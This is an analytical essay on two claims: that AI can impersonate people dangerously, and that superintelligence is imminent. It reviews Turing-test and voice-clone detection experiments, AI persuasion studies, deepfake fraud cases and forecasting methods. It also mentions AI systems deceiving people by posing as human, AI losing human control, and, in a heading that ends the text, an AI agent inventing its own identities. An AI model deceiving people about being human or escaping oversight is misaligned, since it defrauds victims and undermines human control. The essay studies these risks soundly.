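# Dangerous AI impersonation and imminent superintelligence: how strong is the evidence for the timelines?

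## The two claims and the terms they use

Two predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) recur in public debate. One is that AI systems can impersonate people well enough to do serious harm, or soon will be able to. The other is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field, is a year or two away.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed both AI impersonation and superintelligence in a talk at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington in July 2025. He warned of a "significant impending fraud crisis" because AI tools can copy a person's voice, get past a bank's security checks and move money (Fortune, 2025). He also described the risks of superintelligence, including criminals exploiting it and people losing control of it, according to a separate Fortune (2025) account. Predictions that superintelligence is imminent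 have since become more common. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. In November several prominent forecasters moved their dates for related milestones to 2027.

Neither claim, as usually stated, is precise enough to test. "Impersonate", "dangerous", "superintelligence" and "soon" are each used with several meanings, and evidence that supports a claim under one meaning may be irrelevant under another.

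### Levels of impersonation

Impersonation capability is an AI system's ability to pass as a human, or as a specific person, in text, voice or video. The tasks this covers vary widely in difficulty and fall into roughly four levels.

The easiest kind of impersonation is passing as a human, but not as any particular person. A chatbot does this when the person at the other end of a text conversation takes it for a human stranger. The idea goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. Good (1962) recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that Turing had defined "thinking", for his purposes, as the ability to answer questions in a human manner over a teleprinter. The judge in such a test has no particular person to compare the machine with, so general fluency may be enough.

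Passing as a named person in a recording is harder in one way, because the fake has to match a real person. It is easier in other ways, because the forger has time to make many versions and keep the best one, and nobody can ask the recording questions. The fake may be a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, or, more broadly, a deepfake, which is synthetic or altered audio, image or video showing a real person saying or doing something they did not.

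Live impersonation of a named person has neither advantage. The system has to reply within a second or so, in the right voice, to unscripted remarks, some of which may concern things only the real person would know. The voiceprint checks that Altman criticised fall somewhere between recorded and live impersonation. Software compares the caller's voice with a stored sample, so a clone has to match the sound but does not have to hold a conversation. Voice and video also differ. NDTV's *"Crazy Thing": OpenAI's Sam Altman Warns Of AI Voice Fraud Crisis* describes voice clones as a present threat and video clones as one that will come "eventually".

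The hardest level is sustained impersonation, which means keeping up the pretence for weeks, or across many victims at once, without human help. Mimicry is a small part of this. The system also has to keep track of what it has told each person, keep its story consistent, respond to suspicion and choose when to ask for money. A human fraudster with a voice-cloning tool can do all of that himself, so a months-long fraud that used a cloned voice is evidence for sustained impersonation by AI only if investigators can show that no person was directing it.

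### What "dangerous" can mean

In the weakest sense, a dangerous capability is technically possible, meaning that someone with enough skill, money and patience can do it at least once. One good demonstration is enough to show this. In a stronger sense, ordinary criminals can use the capability, which depends on the price of the tools and how much sample audio and skill they require. The strongest sense is measurable harm, meaning losses that would not have occurred without the AI. This is the hardest to establish because fraudsters posed as relatives and bank officials over the telephone long before voice cloning existed. A count of frauds involving cloned voices will overstate what AI added if some of the callers would have succeeded without it.

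Altman's talk shows how easily a speaker can slide from one kind of claim to another. He made a claim about technical possibility when he said that AI had "fully defeated most of the ways that people authenticate currently", passwords excepted. When he spoke of a "fraud crisis", he was forecasting harm. Even if the technical claim was true in July 2025, the forecast could still prove wrong, for instance if banks dropped voiceprints in time or criminals found older methods cheaper.

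### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence goes well beyond that, but definitions differ on how far. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, defines it in *AI Futures Model* (2025) as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports him warning of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Mowshowitz (2026) uses the word more loosely in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in an AI newsletter, applying it even to a system that can fully automate AI research and perhaps little else. Systems meeting these three descriptions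 could easily arrive years apart.

Uneven abilities make the thresholds even harder to place. Turner calls AI capabilities "spiky". He told NDTV that current systems are "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, because OpenAI's internal models had solved problems that had been open for decades, but that AI can still fall short on common sense. Such a system could meet a definition based on some average of its skills years before its weakest skill was good enough to meet one that requires superiority at virtually everything.

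The reasoning behind the second claim is much older than the present technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a chronology of early arguments, reports that Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how machines could outstrip people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed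 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect AI to keep improving after it passes the human level, but it doesn't establish how fast. If each round of improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could be very slow, and researchers are now doing a good deal of modelling to work out whether it would be.

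The term "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased him as speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary technological progress in mind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, tied the word to superhuman intelligence. Vinge meant a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because minds greater than ours would be driving progress, including progress towards still greater minds. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from October 2026, explains the comparison with physics, in which a singularity is a point where the usual equations stop making sense, though Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy.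 The term now mostly means a supposed point at which self-reinforcing AI progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows.

Vinge also distinguished two things that people still call "superintelligence". "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, because a dog's mind run at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. He also considered that he might be wrong, in which case hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

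Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with people less and less involved. Mowshowitz concedes that it has no single starting moment, but he thinks it is still useful to speak of the point at which it has clearly begun, when people are increasingly left out of the process and progress drives further progress. Because it has no single starting moment, two people can agree on every fact about how an AI company works today and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under way.

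### Milestones on the way

Because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are such loose terms, the AI Futures Project forecasts narrower events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. SAR is reached roughly when an AI company, forced to choose, would prefer a research department made up only of AIs to one made up of the world's best human researchers working without AI. People might still be worth employing alongside the AIs at that point, since the comparison is only with humans who have no AI to help them. A SAR has to be good at AI research but could be mediocre at other work, such as law.

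The broader milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), defined as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which sounds like a somewhat lower bar because most office work does not require a top expert. TED-AI falls a little short of the group's definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to be "much better" rather than "better".

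So a forecast of SAR in 2027 implies superintelligence in 2027 only if a SAR would quickly build its successors. Many forecasters believe it would, and they may be right, but that claim needs its own evidence.

People also give timelines for different events. Mowshowitz lists several, including when a system with given abilities will exist, when it will change the physical world, when human decisions will no longer affect the outcome, and when visible takeover and human extinction will occur. "Superintelligence is imminent" is, on its face, a claim about the first.

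### Timelines, medians and conditions

Vinge was more careful about dates than many who came after him. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising great things within the next thirty, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Such a range is a crude version of what forecasters now call a timeline, a probability distribution over when a defined milestone will arrive. The forecaster divides 100% among the possible dates, keeping some for "never". The result is commonly summarized by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, or by its mode, the single most likely year.

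A median date can suggest much more certainty than the forecaster has. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 considers two cases for a milestone. In the fast case, AI speeds up AI research, and the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2028. In the slow case, some obstacle delays or prevents it, leaving a 25% chance of arrival spread evenly over 2028 to 2030 and a 75% chance that it comes later or never. The table gives the combined forecast for two ways of weighting the cases.

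| Arrival | Fast case 60%, slow case 40% | Fast case 40%, slow case 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 54% | 36% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 16% | 19% |
| After 2030, or never | 30% | 45% |
| Median | early December 2027 | end of 2029 |

With the first weighting, the forecaster can truthfully report both a median of late 2027 and a 30% chance of still waiting at the start of 2031. The second weighting changes confidence in the fast case by only twenty percentage points, yet the median moves by two years. A large change in someone's median may therefore reflect a fairly modest change of mind. In both columns, 2027 remains the most likely single year.

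Newspapers have mixed up different kinds of estimate when reporting how the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed. When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the year in the title was a mode, the single most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, also from the group, gives the median dates for AGI at that time as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with the date the group's new model gave when every parameter was set to its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of the model's full range of results. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. His median date for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Some of the same articles also wrongly suggested that the group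 had been confident in the 2027 date.

Many timelines are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Converting this to an unconditional forecast requires estimating how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and the chance of no slowdown is 70%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so the milestone is less likely than not to arrive by that date, even though the view of the technology hasn't changed. If governments or companies halted development, 2027 could pass without SAR and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Lifland and colleagues are themselves urging a pause, which would mean their condition was not met.

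A forecast sometimes depends on a condition that is itself disputed. One of the simple models consulted predicts superintelligence in about a year "conditional on a software-only singularity", meaning that AI keeps speeding up its own progress through better software, without needing more chips. Anyone who doubts that this will happen has no reason to be persuaded by the date.

"Imminent" also needs a cut-off, and about two years is reasonable, which from late 2026 means by the end of 2028. This covers Turner's year to 18 months with some room to spare. It also separates the claim from the vaguer one that superintelligence might come within a decade, which many people who reject the shorter date would accept. Turner's "could" doesn't specify a probability. A 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would be alarming, but it would also mean that superintelligence is probably not imminent.

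### Why the two claims travel together

Part of the reason is that Turing's test made passing for human the mark of a thinking machine, so a reader who half-remembers it may well take a convincing cloned voice as a sign that machine intelligence has nearly caught up with human intelligence. Some of the same people also make both claims, as Altman's talk shows. The claims also have a real connection in the literature on AI risk. NDTV reports that Turner named persuasion, along with strategic thinking and cybersecurity, among the abilities that would matter most in an AI that did not reliably follow human intentions.

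A system better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks would presumably be an excellent impersonator, but AI can impersonate people well without being superintelligent, because copying a voice is a narrow skill. The harm it does depends heavily on how banks check identity and what criminals find profitable, neither of which has much to do with how soon AI can run a research laboratory.

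A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Cloned-voice fraud is about as likely if superintelligence is two years away as if it is twenty years away, so the ratio is close to one, and another such fraud should barely change anyone's estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. Similarly, much of the evidence about AI research is weak evidence about impersonation, because a model that proves hard theorems may be no better than last year's at imitating a relative's voice on the phone.

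Sustained impersonation is the exception because it requires abilities that automated research also needs. To deceive many people for weeks without human direction, a system would have to plan, keep track of its past actions and recover from mistakes over long stretches of work. A well-documented case would therefore be some evidence on both questions.

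## Experiments on whether people can tell AI from a person

Researchers have tested AI impersonation in text, voice, images and video. In most of the experiments, people get a mixture of real and artificial material and say which is which. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how well someone would do by guessing.

### What 50% accuracy means

A listener who hears 50 real and 50 fake recordings can score about 50% without being able to tell them apart, either by guessing at random or by calling every recording real. A score of 60% is therefore worse than it sounds, since it is only ten more correct answers in a hundred than she would expect from guessing.

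The share of fakes that fool people also means little without the share of real examples they judge to be real. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners took 58% of voice clones for human, and only 62% of real voices. Their average accuracy across the two kinds of voice was therefore 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. D-prime measures how well people can tell two things apart, separately from any general leaning towards one answer. It is zero when they can't tell them apart at all, and here it averaged 0.10, not significantly above zero.

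Scores well below 50% mean that people are picking up a real difference between the AI and the person but misreading it. Somebody who is wrong 73% of the time would be right 73% of the time if she reversed all her answers.

### Text conversations with a stranger

The best-known recent experiment on text is a version of Turing's test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one AI, both presenting themselves as human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. This three-party format is probably harder for the AI than a one-on-one chat, because the interrogator can compare it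 directly with a real person.

An AI system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human. The table gives the rates from 1,023 games.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
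| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was an instruction to answer as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the models received little more than background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen dismiss the objection that the credit belongs to the people who wrote the instruction as "a distinction without a difference". For judging danger they are right, since a fraudster can write instructions too. The result doesn't show that AI can pass as human in general, though. Short, slangy answers from a shy young person suit a five-minute game between strangers, but a supposed bank official who wrote that way would convince hardly anyone.

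ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators weren't choosing at random. They judged it to be the human in 23% of its games, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so they could spot a weak imitation. This is still surprisingly high for such a crude program, and some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

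Weak questioning may also explain some of the machines' success. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried to make it ignore its instructions, but few did either. Written dialogue can also contain clues that a careful judge could use. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two dialogues was between two humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time.

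Jones and Bergen suggested that longer games might be a harder test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a longer test, in which judges gave about five assessments a game. It was held in Finnish, and the language and culture might have made imitation harder. At the end of 36 games, the judges had identified the respondents correctly in 17, incorrectly in 16, and were undecided in three. This met the criterion for passing that the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, however, the true rate of correct answers when judges reached a decision could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so the result doesn't rule out that judges can do better than chance.

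Longer discussions may not help people spot AI if they can only read them. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell human online discussions from AI-generated ones, and length had no significant effect on their accuracy. With threads of 16 posts, their accuracy approached chance, possibly because they lost focus. None of this tests whether an AI can keep up a pretence for weeks, which sustained impersonation requires.

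### Cloned voices

A voice clone can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. They tested whether the clones sounded human with one group of listeners, and whether they sounded like the original speakers with another.

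In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips, with different words in each clip, and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener said "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not just saying "same" to every pair.

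In the naturalness test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew that some clips were artificial and had heard examples of both. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, or roughly 64% overall. This is clearly better than guessing, but they still missed about four clones in ten.

The experiment can't establish that a warning caused the difference between the two groups, because the groups also answered different questions. A listener might correctly think that a clip sounds like the same speaker and also suspect that a machine produced it.

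Lavan and colleagues asked listeners only whether the voices sounded human. The 50 listeners heard 40 real voices and clones of the same speakers, and scored the 52% calculated above. Barrington and colleagues' listeners scored 64%, and differences in the recordings may explain part of the gap. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, and removed breaths and other noises from both the real and cloned versions, which may have taken away some of the clues that a real voice gives. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged naturalness more accurately when clips were longer and unscripted, as much of a real telephone conversation would be.

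Lavan and colleagues also found that whether a voice sounds real depends on the other voices people hear with it, and convincing clones can apparently make people doubt real voices. They played the same 40 human recordings to another group of 50 people, this time alongside generic AI voices that did not copy a particular person. These listeners called 81% of the real voices human, compared with 62% when the real voices were played alongside clones. They called 41% of the generic voices human, so their overall accuracy was about 70%. In a further experiment with all three types, listeners called 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices human.

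People seem to detect machines more often in spoken conversation than in a short clip. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test of systems that listen and reply in speech, human judges were right about 73% of the time overall and about 84% of the time on dialogues between a person and a machine. The systems were not imitating a named person, so the test is evidence about whether AI sounds human, but only weak evidence about whether it can pass as someone's daughter. AI judges did much worse than people on this test. Nine models averaged 45%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

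Brief training may not help much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial speech after short training, but the listeners got no better at telling the two apart.

The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study all judged strangers' voices, and those in Lavan and colleagues' study presumably did too. Parents know their own child's voice far better, which should make them harder to fool with a clone, but they are also less likely to listen critically when the child sounds distressed.

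### Faces and video

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies that measured how accurately people detected photorealistic fake faces in still images. In many of them, untrained participants performed close to chance on high-quality fakes. These results are relevant to false profile pictures, but they are evidence only for the easiest level of impersonation, because an invented face does not have to match a real person's.

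Results for video vary more. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which Diel and colleagues found that people identify manipulated videos less reliably than authentic ones and that brief training or feedback helps only modestly. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes one experiment in which overall accuracy was 57.6%, even though some participants had a financial incentive to do well and others had read about the harm deepfakes can cause.

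At the other end, Barrington and colleagues cite a large study of fabricated political speeches in which people were right at least 80% of the time. They suggest that differences between the videos probably explain much of the disagreement among these studies. Most people have seen a well-known politician speak many times and have some idea of what he would say, but they don't have that knowledge about a stranger.

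These studies used recordings. On a live video call, the viewer can test the impostor, for instance by asking for an unexpected movement, but may also blame blurred or delayed video on a poor connection. A figure such as 57.6% therefore doesn't measure the chance that someone would detect a fake colleague on a call.

### Imitating one person in writing

An imitation of a named person has to convince people who know that person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, adapted Turing's test to such imitations. An interrogator chats with two people whose names are hidden, one a friend and the other someone pretending to be that friend.

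They first ran the game without AI. Ten groups of three people who knew each other well played 30 rounds in total, and the interrogators picked the right friend in 17, or 57%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 73%, so the interrogators may have been guessing. This baseline suggests that people can impersonate their friends fairly well in a ten-minute text chat.

The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the paper's lead author, drawing on his autobiography, a personality test and an archive of about 434,000 messages. The interrogators were 20 of his friends and colleagues. In ten rounds the AI competed against a human friend who was also impersonating him, and interrogators preferred the AI in seven. In 20 rounds it competed against the lead author, and they picked him in 13. Neither result differs significantly from chance. A fair coin tossed 20 times would split 13 to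 seven or more unevenly about a quarter of the time, so the second result is poor evidence either way on whether friends could tell the difference.

The rules also helped the impersonators. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and in the human games a player who asked an unrelated personal question to check for an impersonator forfeited the round's prize. In ordinary life, a suspicious friend would ask that kind of question. However, the AI was Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by late 2026, and a newer one might do better.

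In a smaller experiment, *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers and seven acquaintances of one person chose between that person's real replies and simulated ones. The strangers chose some of the simulations at least as often as the real replies, while the acquaintances chose the real replies most often. With 12 judges, this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if AI can imitate a plausible human more easily than a particular one.

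Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested whether AI can reproduce what a person thinks. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers, except the answers to the questions being tested, and asked it to respond as that person would. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic.

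On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. Many questions have more than two options, so random answers would match 35% of the time. Always giving the sample's most common answer would match 59.3%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, which is a realistic ceiling for the simulations. The simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between 59.3% and that ceiling. With only basic demographic facts, the model scored 60.4%, barely better than always giving the most common answer.

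Results for behaviour were much weaker. In the economic games, the simulations predicted people's choices no more closely than the average choice did. Park and colleagues' method seems to predict what people report about themselves better than what they do when money is at stake.

Later tests have also been less favourable. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, who built "digital twins" from more than 500 answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with the real person's at only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This figure isn't directly comparable with Park and colleagues' 72.8%, because a simulation can match many answers just by giving the most common ones, while a correlation measures whether it tracks the differences between people. But Park and colleagues' own correlation was 0.64 on survey questions with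 ordered answers, so the different measures don't fully explain the gap. The two teams also used different outcomes and different models, and either could account for it.

All of this is indirect evidence about impersonation. A fraudster posing as someone's brother needs to sound right about family matters for a few minutes, but seldom needs to know how much confidence the brother has in Congress.

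### Changing what people believe and do

An imitation does harm only when somebody acts on it, so experiments on persuasion are also relevant. The largest comparison of AI with skilled humans at persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

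In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

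| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's additional effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI with a tool that also showed them what it would have said in their place, but AI still beat them by about four points.

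When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human message length and reply speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI also made far fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

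Participants rated the slower AI as more humanlike. An AI posing as a person in a chat can hardly send 300 words instantly without arousing suspicion, so it would probably have to slow down and lose the advantage that made it more persuasive than experts. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and an operator could run many copies at once.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

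AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading is reassuring about lasting political influence but less so about fraud, because a victim only has to send the money once.

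The donation experiment differs substantially from phishing, in which a criminal sends a false message to get someone to click a link or give up a password. Participants had agreed to take part, typically chatted for about ten minutes, and could lose no more than £1 to a genuine charity. Phishing targets usually haven't agreed to anything and are asked to decide quickly. AI's success with donations makes success at phishing more plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how often people would click a phishing link.

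### Warned participants and busy victims

Participants in most detection experiments know that some of the material is fake, often about half of it, and their only task is to identify it. Someone answering the phone at work has had no warning and is thinking about other things. Almost all of her calls are also genuine, which makes detection much harder than the laboratory figures suggest.

Suppose that one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a listener is as good at detecting clones as the average participant in Barrington and colleagues' naturalness test. She has a 61% chance of catching the clone, but she will also wrongly suspect about 33% of the 999 real callers, or some 326 people. On average, she would wrongly suspect more than 500 real callers for every clone she caught. If she instead trusted everyone, she would be right 99.9% of the time but catch no clones. Most people sensibly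 do something close to this, and fraudsters exploit it.

The identity test matches her situation more closely, since those listeners had no warning and mostly accepted the clone as the same speaker. People may also feel sure when they are wrong. In the all-human version of Wellyanto and colleagues' game, interrogators who chose the wrong person were on average 72% confident in their choice.

In other ways, the victim of a real call is better placed than listeners in the voice-clone experiments, who couldn't ask a question, hang up or ring the real person back. A caller who wants money also has to ask for it, and the request may be suspicious however good the voice is. The 83% from the identity test therefore doesn't measure how many cloned-voice calls would succeed. A bank that always calls customers back on a known number could stop a clone that no listener can detect, but a frightened relative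 might pay a caller whose imitation is poor.

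## Recorded cases of AI impersonation

Criminals have used AI-generated voices in fraud since at least 2019, when they copied the voice of a German chief executive to deceive the head of his company's British energy subsidiary. They stole $240,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Deepfake fraud* (2026). The best-documented frauds since then have been much larger, but in nearly all of them people used AI for one part of an otherwise familiar scheme.

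### Video calls in Hong Kong and Singapore

The most cited case involves Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in London, asking for secret payments. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, and afterwards sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026), a Czech report, says the fraud came to light when the employee checked whether the payments had gone through and found nobody at the firm knew about them. As far as is known, police have never identified the culprits.

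Accounts differ on how much the fakes could do. Lupa.cz says that the colleagues on the screen answered questions. The Hong Kong police said that the fakes asked the employee for a self-introduction but otherwise mainly gave orders until the call ended abruptly, as Help Net Security's *Deepfaked video conference call makes employee send $25 million to scammers* (2024) reported at the time. The police account is probably the better one because it is closer to the investigation. If it is right, the call was nearer to a recording than to live impersonation. However, the fraudsters followed it up with one-on-one video calls, and it isn't clear how those worked.

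A similar fraud in Singapore cost one victim at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). Police disclosed in May 2026 that he had attended a Zoom meeting with what seemed to be Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials. Police later obtained footage of the meeting, according to CNA's *Police obtain footage of fake Zoom meeting in scam impersonating PM Wong*. The speech did not match the speakers' lips and all came through a single account, so police concluded that the fraudsters had laid false audio over recorded video. The fraudsters had tailored the fake to the victim, whose attendance the false prime minister acknowledged. The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong* reports that the victim grew suspicious after paying and contacted the real official whose name the fraudsters had used to invite him. The loss was far smaller than Arup's, but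 the evidence of AI use is unusually good because investigators examined the video itself.

### Cloned executives and lawyers

The most costly single case of 2026 was probably at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In February its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller with the voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request, and the chairman told his finance department to send €95 million ($108 million). Fideuram noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped it recover about €53 million, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). About €36 million is still missing. Those two amounts leave €6 million unexplained, but Báo Mới's *Chủ tịch ngân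 hàng lớn nhất nước Ý bị lừa*, a Vietnamese summary of Italian and other coverage, puts the recovered sum between €53 million and €59 million.

Reuters relied on two unnamed sources for the claim that AI cloned the lawyer's voice, and both banks declined to comment. The theft is better established than AI's role in it. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports two more cases at banks, involving €24 million and about €2 million.

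American prosecutors allege a larger total in an indictment unsealed on 5 November 2026. They accuse three men of taking about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026 by posing as chief executives and lawyers. The gang allegedly targeted thousands of companies, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). No court has yet tested these accusations. The indictment itemises six alleged thefts totalling roughly $32 million, about a quarter of the money, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*. The largest was $11.58 million from a British financial technology company.

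Prosecutors say the men used AI to copy the chief executive's voice, and sometimes his image, on phone and video calls. One defendant apparently played the lawyers himself, without AI. He kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", according to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026). If the allegations are true, AI helped people impersonate executives live, but people still chose the victims and ran the fraud. The case is therefore not an example of sustained impersonation by AI.

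### Two political cases

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Recipients reported the calls, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning them. The US Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. No one knows how many voters stayed home because of the call.

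In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two. The episode became public through a State Department cable that warned diplomats in early July, and officials told reporters that the attempts had failed. Both cases show that criminals and pranksters can copy a famous voice, but they provide little evidence about whether a cloned voice can fool someone in a live conversation, because automated calls and voicemails are one-way.

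### An AI agent that invented its own identities

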